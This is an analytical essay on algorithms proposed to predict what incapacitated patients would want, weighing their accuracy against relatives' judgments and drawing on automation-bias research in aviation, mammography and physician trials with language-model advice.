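# Automation bias and undue influence when algorithms predict what incapacitated patients would want

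## Decisions for patients who cannot speak, and the tools that predict their wishes

When illness or injury leaves an adult unable to make medical decisions, someone else has to make them. In countries that prize individual choice, that person (usually a relative) should choose what the patient would have chosen, but relatives often do not know what that is. Since 2007, bioethicists have proposed algorithms, called preference predictors, to estimate it. A preference predictor would give the family and clinicians more evidence. It could also distort their judgment, for example if an exhausted family follows a wrong prediction or drops an objection it should have pressed. In this setting, undue influence means influence on the decision that exceeds what the evidence behind the prediction warrants, or that bypasses the decision-maker's own reasons.

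*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues, July 2024), an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, describes a patient called Ms. P. She is in intensive care because of sepsis and failing lungs. A ventilator has kept her breathing for nearly a week, and her kidneys are about to fail. Low blood pressure and lack of oxygen have already damaged her brain. Her children must soon decide whether to start dialysis, and may then have to decide about a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) and a feeding tube. They try to recall any conversation that might show what she would want.

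The editorial then adds an algorithm to the example. Suppose the children doubt that dialysis will help their mother, but the algorithm predicts that she would want it, based partly on Facebook posts from three years ago. Since then the children may have watched her quality of life decline, and they know that she liked to look happy in front of her friends. They have no obvious rule for weighing their own account of her against the one the algorithm inferred from data.

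### Who decides, and by what standard

Competent patients make their own treatment decisions, and some leave an advance directive, a document that sets out how they want to be treated if they lose capacity. Most people never write one, and existing directives often give no clear guidance for the situation that arises. The decision then passes to a surrogate, usually a relative, who decides on the patient's behalf. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health who helped devise the first proposed tool for predicting patients' wishes, told Stacey Kusterbeck of Relias Media that about 20 percent of people have named a surrogate. For everyone else, clinicians turn to the next of kin in an order set by law. By the estimates Wendler cited, someone other than the patient makes more than 75 percent of end-of-life decisions.

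Surrogates use two standards, usually in this order: substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and best interests, which means choosing what is best for the patient overall. According to *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014), the surrogate first makes a best estimate of the patient's wishes and turns to the patient's clinical interests only if the wishes remain unclear.

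Ms. P's children have concerns that fall under both standards. They doubt that dialysis will help her, which is partly a judgment about her interests. A prediction that she would want dialysis does not contradict that doubt, since people sometimes want treatment that will do them little good. But the children also think that her present state does not fit the values they knew in her. That is a claim about what she would choose, and the prediction does contradict it. A family or clinicians could easily take the prediction as an answer to both concerns. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues fear that a team might feel bound by a prediction because substituted judgment takes priority over best interests. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue for using predictors in best-interests decisions as well.

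### What the tools take in and give out

A Patient Preference Predictor (PPP or P3) estimates a patient's wishes from the stated preferences of similar people. When Rid and Wendler described the PPP, nobody had built one. Under their plan, a representative sample of adults would answer a survey of roughly 110 to 130 questions. Most would be about the respondent, covering characteristics such as age, education, religion, political views, perceived quality of life and experience of caring for sick relatives. The rest would ask about general goals of care and then present 10 to 20 scenarios in which the respondent has lost capacity. Each scenario would specify the severity of the impairment, the burden of the treatment, and the possible outcomes, including their likelihood and duration. A statistical model would then link the personal characteristics to the treatment choices.

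Rid and Wendler give the example of a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury, with less than a 1 percent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Clinicians would enter her characteristics and situation into the patient preference predictor (PPP), which would return the probability that she would want a given treatment. That probability also indicates how likely the prediction is to be wrong. Rid and Wendler recognized that this could undermine their aim of easing the burden on relatives, because a surrogate who had felt sure might now be given a numerical chance of making a mistake.

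Critics objected that a forecast based on data from strangers fails to respect the patient as an individual, even if it is accurate on average. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. The P4 would be a large language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, trained further (fine-tuned) on the patient's own data. Possible sources range from health records and answers to medical questionnaires to emails, blog posts, Facebook "likes" and purchase histories. Developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it during training. Someone would have to choose how much more, and a family looking at the output could not see that choice.

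Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict both whether a patient would want a treatment and how the patient would want the decision made, such as how much the family should take part. It would also predict how strong these preferences are and how certain the patient is about them. Because the P4 is a language model, it would give these predictions in prose, and Earp and colleagues acknowledge that such models can produce confident text regardless of how well founded it is.

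The two tools can give opposite answers for the same person. Earp and colleagues illustrate this with S, a 26-year-old married woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, who depends on artificial nutrition and hydration. A PPP might find that most young women of similar background would not want tube feeding to continue, while a P4 trained on her own writing might indicate a high chance that she would. Both outputs are hypothetical, but a hospital with access to both tools would have to decide which one to consult, or what to do when they disagree. That choice could determine whether the family is told that she would want tube feeding continued or stopped.

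Neither tool is fully independent of the relatives it is meant to help. Using a PPP requires a description of the patient, which comes mainly from relatives. Rid and Wendler note that surrogates may project their own religious attitude onto the patient. One version of the P4 would be trained directly on answers from people close to the patient. A son who reports that his mother was devout because he is devout might therefore take the prediction as independent confirmation of what he already believed. Facts such as age and gender carry less of this risk, and the problem would mostly go away if a PPP worked well on those alone.

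### Where a prediction could enter the decision

The clinician preparing to meet the family could be the first to see a prediction. Rid and Wendler would consult a PPP only when it is unclear both what the patient would want and which treatment best serves her clinical interests. Someone has to judge whether a case meets this condition and fit it to the survey's categories, deciding whether the impairment is moderate or severe and whether the burden of treatment is low or intermediate. These are clinical judgments, and in ambiguous cases a different classification could change the prediction. The clinician who made them would enter the meeting knowing the prediction, which could affect which options she describes first and how long she spends on each.

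The proposals mostly envision using the prediction in family meetings, as part of shared decision-making between clinicians and surrogates, but its role there is unsettled. Rid and Wendler mention offering it as additional information or using it as a weak or strong default recommendation, and they want a controlled trial to compare the effects on families. Earp and colleagues think patients should say in advance, where possible, whether they want a P4 and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. Where relatives hold legal authority, Earp and colleagues think the relatives should determine its role.

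Disputes are different because people have already taken sides. S's husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Rid and Wendler hope that knowing the patient's likely wishes would reduce conflict among relatives, and between relatives and clinicians. It may, but a prediction could also strengthen one side's case, and the other side could not question it as they could question a cousin or a nurse. The quarrel might then end without anyone having learned more about S.

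Finally, the prediction could go into the patient's chart, where clinicians who were not at the meeting would read it, possibly without the caveats that came with it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, discusses a related suggestion that a P4 could draft a person's advance directive while she can still approve or edit it. This would let the one person who can correct the prediction do so. The draft might sway her too, but she would be deciding for herself.

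### How often the predictions are right

A predictor has to be at least as accurate as the patient's relatives. The usual estimate of their accuracy comes from a 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. When surrogates were asked what the patient would choose in a described scenario, they matched the patient's own answer about 68 percent of the time. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time.

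In 2025, Starke and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* that their machine-learning prototype reached a highest mean accuracy of 70.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues welcome this as a promising early result and note the irony that two of the prototype's developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier doubted that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) could work any time soon. The prototype used somewhat different methods from the fine-tuned language model that the P4 proposal calls for, so 70.6 percent is not the accuracy of a P4. Its developers compared it with typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy in the literature and found it on par or better. Its advantage over the 68 percent figure for surrogates is under three points, and a tool with this accuracy would still be wrong in about three cases out of ten.

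Both figures come from hypothetical scenarios. Researchers ask competent people what they would want in an imagined situation, then check how well a relative or an algorithm guesses the answer. People do not always choose in a real crisis what they chose on a questionnaire, and there is no good way to test predictions against real choices because an incapacitated patient cannot confirm them. She may die after clinicians withhold treatment, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and comparing predictions with preferences recorded shortly beforehand, but they concede that this does not solve the problem.

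A doctor who accepts a wrong automated diagnosis may find out when the patient gets worse, but a family that accepts a wrong prediction of their mother's wishes will probably never find out. Experience would therefore do little to teach families, or the clinicians who see many of them, when to distrust the tool.

### No predictor is in routine use

As of October 2026, no preference predictor appears to be in routine clinical use. The most direct evidence is a year-old Ars Technica article, *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025), in which experts who conduct or follow this research confirmed that no hospital had deployed one. The article also reported that one researcher, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, was taking first steps toward a pilot at a US medical facility. No later report of a hospital using such a system has surfaced, though a small local trial might not make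 the news.

The developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Earp and colleagues wrote in their 2026 reply that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of the P4. Developers at the National University of Singapore call their system a proof of concept in NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* and cite 86.7 percent agreement between participants and an early prototype. That figure comes from *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 15 people in four workshops trained agents to act as their own proxies for advance care planning. It isn't comparable to the 68 and 70.6 percent above, because the sample is very small and the figure measures how far people agreed with an agent they had trained themselves.

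Researchers have therefore been unable to observe in routine practice whether predictions sway real families. The evidence on undue influence, and the terms used to describe it, come from other tasks, such as clinicians' use of automated diagnostic advice. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation, as Ms. P's doctors would if they started dialysis because of a wrong prediction about her wishes. An omission error is missing something because the automated system did not flag it, for instance if nobody asked the children about the past three years because the output did not warn that the posts were old. Anchoring is the pull of a first value on a later judgment, even when that value deserves little weight. If the children saw "80 percent likely to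 want dialysis" before they compared their own memories, their estimate might end up closer to 80 percent than their memories alone would suggest.

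## How far a prediction should move a decision

To call an influence undue, we need some idea of how much influence would have been right. Suppose Ms. P's daughter thinks her mother would refuse dialysis, then learns that the algorithm predicts she would accept it. If the daughter changes her mind, the algorithm has influenced her, but good evidence ought to change people's minds. Probability theory gives a rough benchmark for how much the prediction should change her view.

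### Weighing two fallible answers

The daughter and the algorithm can be treated as two sources that each give a yes-or-no answer on whether Ms. P would want dialysis. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by its source's accuracy divided by its source's error rate. For a surrogate who is right 68 percent of the time, that factor is 0.68/0.32, or 2.125. For a predictor with the 70.6 percent accuracy of the Swiss prototype, it is 0.706/0.294, or 2.40.

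The calculation assumes that yes and no are equally likely before either source answers, that each source is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and that the two sources make mistakes independently.

If the daughter and the algorithm agree, their factors multiply: 2.125 × 2.40 gives odds of about 5.1 to 1, or an 84 percent chance that the shared answer is right. If they disagree, the factors work against each other: 2.40/2.125 gives odds of 1.13 to 1 for the algorithm's answer, a 53 percent chance. That is close to a coin toss. The same result in numbers of patients, out of 100:

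| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Surrogate right** | 48 | 20 |
| **Surrogate wrong** | 23 | 9 |

The predictor and the surrogate agree about 57 patients and are right about 48 of them. They disagree about the other 43 patients, and the predictor is right about 23 of these and the surrogate about 20.

If the daughter saw the prediction before she had formed a view and simply adopted it, her agreement adds no evidence, because she would have matched the prediction whatever it was. The two matching answers are then 70.6 percent likely to be right, though the clinician may think the figure is 84 percent. Weaker influence also makes agreement less reliable. If half of the relatives who would have disagreed give way instead, matching answers are about 75 percent likely to be right.

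Copying the predictor does not lower average accuracy. A family that always follows it is right about 71 patients in 100, and no rule that uses only the family's own yes-or-no answer and the predictor's can do better. But copying makes it impossible to tell which 43 of those 100 cases are doubtful. When the two answers are independent, clinicians can take a disagreement as a sign that the question is still open. They can then call a sister, look for old letters, or conclude that nobody knows the patient's wishes and decide by her best interests.

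Deference makes more sense when the predictor is much more accurate than the relatives. A hypothetical predictor with 85 percent accuracy has a factor of 5.67 (0.85/0.15), so when it disagreed with a surrogate who was 68 percent accurate, it would be right about 73 percent of the time. A daughter who deferred to it would be acting sensibly, unless she had a particular reason to trust her own knowledge. She would still give up the right answer in more than a quarter of such disagreements.

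### When the assumptions fail

People often do not split evenly on a treatment. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports on 200 patient-surrogate pairs who considered a hypothetical stroke and a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates matched the patients' answers 96 percent of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering yes for everybody would have scored 97.5 percent. Surrogates predicted five refusals, and only one was correct. A high overall accuracy can therefore include predicted refusals that are right only one time in five, and the same could be true of an algorithm. A PPP also already draws on how often people choose a treatment, so a family that reasons "most people want this, and the computer agrees" may be counting the same fact twice.

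Relatives and a predictor can also make the same mistake. The relatives may have supplied the description that the predictor works from, or both may rely on the same stereotype of what a religious woman in her eighties wants. Suppose these shared mistakes raise the number of patients whom both get wrong from 9 to 16 in 100, while each source keeps its overall accuracy. The two now agree about 71 patients instead of 57, but their shared answer is right only 77 percent of the time instead of 84. When they disagree, the predictor is right 54 percent of the time, which is almost the same as before.

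Variation between patients matters more for a particular family. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* points out that Rid and Wendler made their accuracy claim about an "average" person. Their 70.6 percent could, for example, be the average of two equal groups, with 80 percent accuracy for patients with typical views and about 61 percent for patients with unusual ones. When the predictor disagreed with a surrogate who is right 68 percent of the time, it would then be right in 65 percent of cases for typical patients and only 43 percent for unusual ones. The unusual patient's family should trust its own view rather than rely on the overall accuracy figure, and it may well know that she was unusual.

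Surrogates' accuracy also varies. The 68 percent figure is an average from 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, and more than 90 percent of those scenarios involved treatment to save or sustain life. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which accuracy ranged from 17 to 97 percent depending on the scenario, and a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand were markedly more accurate.

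A daughter who talked about dialysis with her mother last spring should defer less to a prediction than one who is guessing. But relatives can tell only roughly how well they know a patient's wishes. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over, found that respondents identified their partners' preferences correctly between 35 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the preference. More than 80 percent felt that they knew their partners' wishes "rather" or "very" well. Those who felt this were more likely to be right, so a relative's confidence is some evidence of accuracy, though many confident people must have been mistaken.

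### Measuring how far people move

Researchers who study advice often use a number called the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the daughter first puts the chance that her mother wants dialysis at 40 percent, sees a prediction of 80 percent, and settles on 60 percent, her weight of advice is the 20 points she moved divided by the 40 points between her first estimate and the prediction, or 0.5. A value of 0 means she ignored the prediction, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the prediction.

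The weight of 0.5 is not enough to tell whether she moved too far. If the tool's 80 percent is well founded and independent of what she knows, combining it with her initial 40 percent (odds of 0.67 × 4) gives about 73 percent. She should then have moved further, with a weight of 0.82. If the tool displays 80 percent but its evidence supports only 60 percent, she should have ended at 50 percent, with a weight of 0.25, so 0.5 was too much. The correct weight can even exceed 1. If she starts at 70 percent and gets independent, well-founded advice of 80 percent, she should end near 90 percent, because two separate sources support the same conclusion.

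Other measures test for appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) score these separately in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch when they receive correct advice. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when they receive wrong advice. Both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason. Researchers therefore need the person's own answer before the advice appears, so they can't apply these measures to a daughter who sees the prediction first.

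Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and could revise each answer after seeing the AI's. Among participants who saw the advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was about 30 percent and relative self-reliance about 72 percent. This means that when these participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 30 percent of the time if it was right and 28 percent of the time if it was wrong. These rates suggest that they were reluctant to change their minds and could hardly tell good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice.

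Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two problems mathematically. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and compare it with the level an ideal reasoner would choose. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with AI help. Participants relied on the AI too much, but this caused little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions.

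Their approach also shows that the choice between predictor and surrogate matters little when the two are about equally accurate. If the predictor is right 70.6 percent of the time and the surrogate 68 percent, an ideal reasoner with no other information would side with the predictor whenever they disagreed. A family that always sided with the surrogate would underrely on the predictor as much as possible and lose 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, which is hard to call a serious error given the uncertainty in both figures. The family would gain little from being told to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, but would benefit from knowing whether it tends to be wrong about patients like their relative.

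Nobody learns what an incapacitated patient would actually have wanted. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading reliance on AI by outcomes even when the outcome eventually becomes known. They would consider it appropriate to follow the AI when one should expect it to do better than the person, even if it turns out to be wrong. A hospital could apply only this "strategy-graded" standard to a real decision about Ms. P. Experiments can still use outcome-based scores when the participants are competent volunteers who can state their own wishes.

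Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found competing definitions and metrics for appropriate reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Relatives are novices in medicine, but they know more about the patient than clinicians do, and few experiments study people in that position.

### The argument for deferring to an algorithm

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an "autonomy algorithm" should have sole authority to decide for some patients, without relatives weighing its prediction. The algorithm would mine medical research, health records and social media to predict the patient's choice. The proposal covers adults who once had capacity, who appointed no decision-maker, who left no directive specifying their treatment preferences, and whose data reveal enough about their values. Patients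 could opt out in advance.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a factual question (what would the patient have chosen?) and a moral claim (that choice is the right one). An algorithm can help only with the factual question. Someone who rejects the moral claim, or thinks it no longer holds when a treatment would plainly harm the patient, has no reason to defer even to a perfect prediction.

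Hubbard and Greenblum argue that the law favors relatives as decision-makers because they usually know the patient best and are motivated to act on her preferences. If those are the reasons, authority should pass to anyone, or anything, that does better on both counts. One objection is that families have a claim of their own, based on their relationship with the patient. Hubbard and Greenblum reply that if this claim were strong enough to override the algorithm, it would also be strong enough to override a competent patient's own choices, which is absurd. But the algorithm only estimates what the patient would choose, and someone can consistently hold that a family must never overrule a competent patient but may overrule an estimate that is wrong three times in ten. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how accurate the algorithm is.

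Hubbard and Greenblum expected the algorithm to be very accurate. They cited studies in which surrogates did no better than someone who guessed the most common preference. They also cited a study in which an algorithm needed 300 Facebook likes to judge someone's personality better than a spouse could. Since personality correlates with some end-of-life preferences, they inferred that algorithms would probably predict those preferences better too. This inference took many steps, and in 2020 they had no working predictor to test it on. The Swiss prototype now offers some support. According to *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), its three models all predicted participants' preferences more accurately than their own partners did. But the 1,811 participants were asked only whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped, and when even the best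 model disagrees with a typical surrogate, the two are about equally likely to be right.

Higher accuracy would not fully justify giving the algorithm sole authority either. If a daughter's answer were 95 percent reliable, perhaps because her mother had discussed this exact situation with her a month earlier, she would be right in 77 percent of her disagreements with the hypothetical predictor with 85 percent accuracy. A rule that always follows the algorithm ignores what she knows.

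Surrogates are often anxious or depressed, may misunderstand the patient's condition, and may confuse her preferences with their own. An algorithm has none of these problems, but Hubbard and Greenblum acknowledge that a for-profit developer could tilt its recommendations toward expensive treatments. They call for independent audits and regulation.

They also consider the complaint that deferring to an algorithm is dehumanizing because it removes deliberation from the decision. They answer that the family can still deliberate, and that a more faithful account of the patient's values is worth the loss. The disagreement is about why families deliberate. If they do so only to discover the patient's preference, a more accurate algorithm can replace their deliberation, but it can't if they also deliberate to take responsibility for the decision.

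Hubbard and Greenblum want a gradual transition that begins with the algorithm as one part of shared decision-making. They would also require families who disagree with its recommendation to provide evidence for their view. That burden would be hard to justify at current accuracy. When the odds are 53 to 47, the family's view has almost as much evidence behind it as the algorithm's, even if the family has nothing in writing.

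### Three senses of undue influence

The dispute over deference shows that people can object to a prediction's influence for different reasons. One is that the prediction got more weight than the evidence behind it supports. Ms. P's daughter makes this mistake if she drops a well-founded belief because of a predictor that is 70.6 percent accurate, even if she thought hard about it. She may have reasoned well from an inflated accuracy figure that someone gave her.

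Another complaint is that the prediction bypassed her reasoning. She may have agreed because she was exhausted, because a percentage looked scientific, or because she did not want to seem difficult in front of the doctors. Deferring to the 85 percent predictor would usually be right, but if she did so out of embarrassment, the evidence played no part in her decision. Her final answer would be the same whether evidence or embarrassment moved her, so a measure such as weight of advice cannot detect the difference.

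The third complaint, usurped authority, concerns who decides. A hospital could present an accurate prediction honestly, give the daughter time to think about it, and still wrong her by treating the result as binding when the decision was hers to make. Hubbard and Greenblum would deny that this wrongs her, because they think authority belongs to the best predictor. Surrogates tend to disagree. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, the opposite of the bias that worried Hubbard and Greenblum. The other five would not use a predictor at all because they had decided on the basis of the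 patient's best interests, so a more accurate one would not meet their objection.

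## Automation bias among clinicians

If Ms. P's doctor sees the prediction first and accepts that Ms. P would want dialysis, the family meeting starts from that assumption. No published experiment appears to have given clinicians correct and incorrect predictions of a patient's wishes and recorded what they did. But since the 1990s, researchers have given wrong automated advice to pilots, radiologists, hospital doctors and students in flight simulators, and their experiments show in some detail how people come to follow it.

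### How a recommendation replaces the evidence

Suppose Ms. P's doctor opens the chart at the start of a night shift and reads "80 percent likely to want dialysis." She could check this by phoning the daughter, reading last year's clinic letters, or asking the nurse what the children have said at the bedside. All of that takes time, and other patients need her. Since the chart already has an answer for Ms. P, she moves on to a patient whose chart has none. When the kidney specialist asks at midnight what Ms. P would want, the doctor repeats the prediction without having collected any other evidence to weigh it against.

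In *Black Box Warning*, a viewpoint on using language models for infectious disease advice, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) attribute automation bias to people's tendency to do whatever takes the least mental effort. They quote the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who concluded that an automated cue makes people less likely to look for further information or to think hard about the information they already have.

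Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a fuller account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), which explained both automation bias and complacency in terms of attention. Researchers had usually studied the two separately. Complacency means failing to monitor a system because it normally works. It appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Checking the automation less is then a fairly reasonable way to divide limited attention, but it means people also check less when the automation has failed.

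People can follow a wrong recommendation even after checking. Ms. P's doctor might skip the call to the daughter. She might call, hear that Ms. P hated the idea of living on machines, and attribute this to the daughter's exhaustion. Or she might listen to the whole call and take in only the parts that fit the prediction. Laboratory experiments have found all of these patterns. Requiring doctors to phone the family before they open the prediction would address the skipped call, but it might do little for a doctor who then reads the prediction and reinterprets what the daughter told her.

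### Commission and omission errors in the cockpit

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the aid. The students who had only their flight instruments performed better and had a much higher response rate.

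In a cockpit, a commission error might be shutting down a healthy engine because the computer recommended it, and an omission error might be overlooking an overheating engine because no alert came. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied wrong advice and missing advice the first time the automation failed, after participants had repeatedly seen it work. Repeated successes give people a reason to stop checking, and many later experiments with clinicians begin with a run of successes or assume the tool already has a good reputation.

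*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared how students handled identical events on identical tasks with and without the aid. The omission errors came from having the aid, not from general inattention. On events where the aid worked properly, students who had it did modestly better, so its overall value depended on how often it failed.

A second person does not necessarily reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that two-person crews were as likely as people flying alone to miss an event that the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow a directive that contradicted other information. Training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Having a nurse, a resident and a consultant in Ms. P's case may therefore not be enough to catch a bad prediction, especially if all of them read the same line in the chart.

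Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerized cockpits fly scenarios in which the automation could lead them into errors. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" confirming cues that had not been there. Ms. P's doctor, asked a week later why she thought her patient wanted dialysis, might sincerely but wrongly recall that a conversation with the children supported the prediction. A chart note that the family agreed would therefore be weaker evidence than it appears.

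### Wrong advice about medical images

Clinicians made errors like these with fairly simple software. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent of cases led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. In another study, faulty alerts in electronic prescribing software raised the number of prescribing errors.

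In the best-known experiment with AI advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. The last column below is an estimate that assumes both accuracy figures refer to those 40 mammograms.

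| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Estimated overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 cases, or 70 percent. By this estimate, the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying, and the most experienced group did about as well as if they had copied. The less experienced readers erred on most cases where the suggestion was wrong and on about one in five where it was correct. In Guo and colleagues' terms for reliance, they lost accuracy mainly by following the system in the wrong cases.

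Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives reasons not to apply these numbers to real clinics. The AI was fake, the readings had no consequences, and the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of the mammogram systems hospitals use. Dratsch and colleagues also showed suggestions in both sets of mammograms, so the fall from about 80 to 20 percent reflects both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

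*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, published by AuntMinnie, describes a 2026 experiment in which a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers made more omission errors, and their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also fixated slightly less often on those images, at 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47, a small change compared with the 32-point drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it, though the gaze data cannot confirm this.

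With the tool, the same readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy breasts it had wrongly marked, up from 21 percent without it. The tool attached a suspicion score to each mark, and a low score may have reassured them. They always read without the tool first, so practice could also account for some of the improvement.

A tool's marks can also draw attention to real lesions. In an eye-tracking study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, AI support improved radiologists' cancer detection, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. With AI, they spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This is efficient when the marks are right, but when a cancer lies outside them, the same habit would produce the misses that Chen's team recorded.

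*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0 percent of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Showing participants which parts of the X-ray the biased model had used did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

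The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. On these figures, the loss from biased predictions would cancel out the gain from good ones if about one prediction in five came from a biased model. This estimate is rough because the standard model also made mistakes and the biased ones were sometimes right.

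### Physicians advised by a language model

A radiology tool gives a category or a mark, whereas the proposed P4 would give its predictions in prose, so trials in which physicians read wrong advice from a language model are a closer comparison. The clearest example is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint on a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

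Blinded graders gave the physicians' reasoning an average score of 84.9 percent in the group with intact advice and 73.3 percent in the group with planted errors, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. If the advice did no harm in the three cases where the second group received it intact, that group must have lost about 28 points of reasoning score on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the planted errors lowered scores even though some physicians seem not to have used the advice.

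The trial shows that physicians did worse with wrong AI recommendations than with right ones. Because both groups had AI advice, it cannot show how these physicians would have done on their own. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so a newer model that makes fewer errors would not make the result obsolete, though physicians would encounter wrong recommendations less often.

In the follow-up trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. As a possible remedy, half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light color and a score based on ratings from three other language models. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher, although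 the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The rate at which physicians follow wrong advice can therefore change, and a warning about the particular case may help them.

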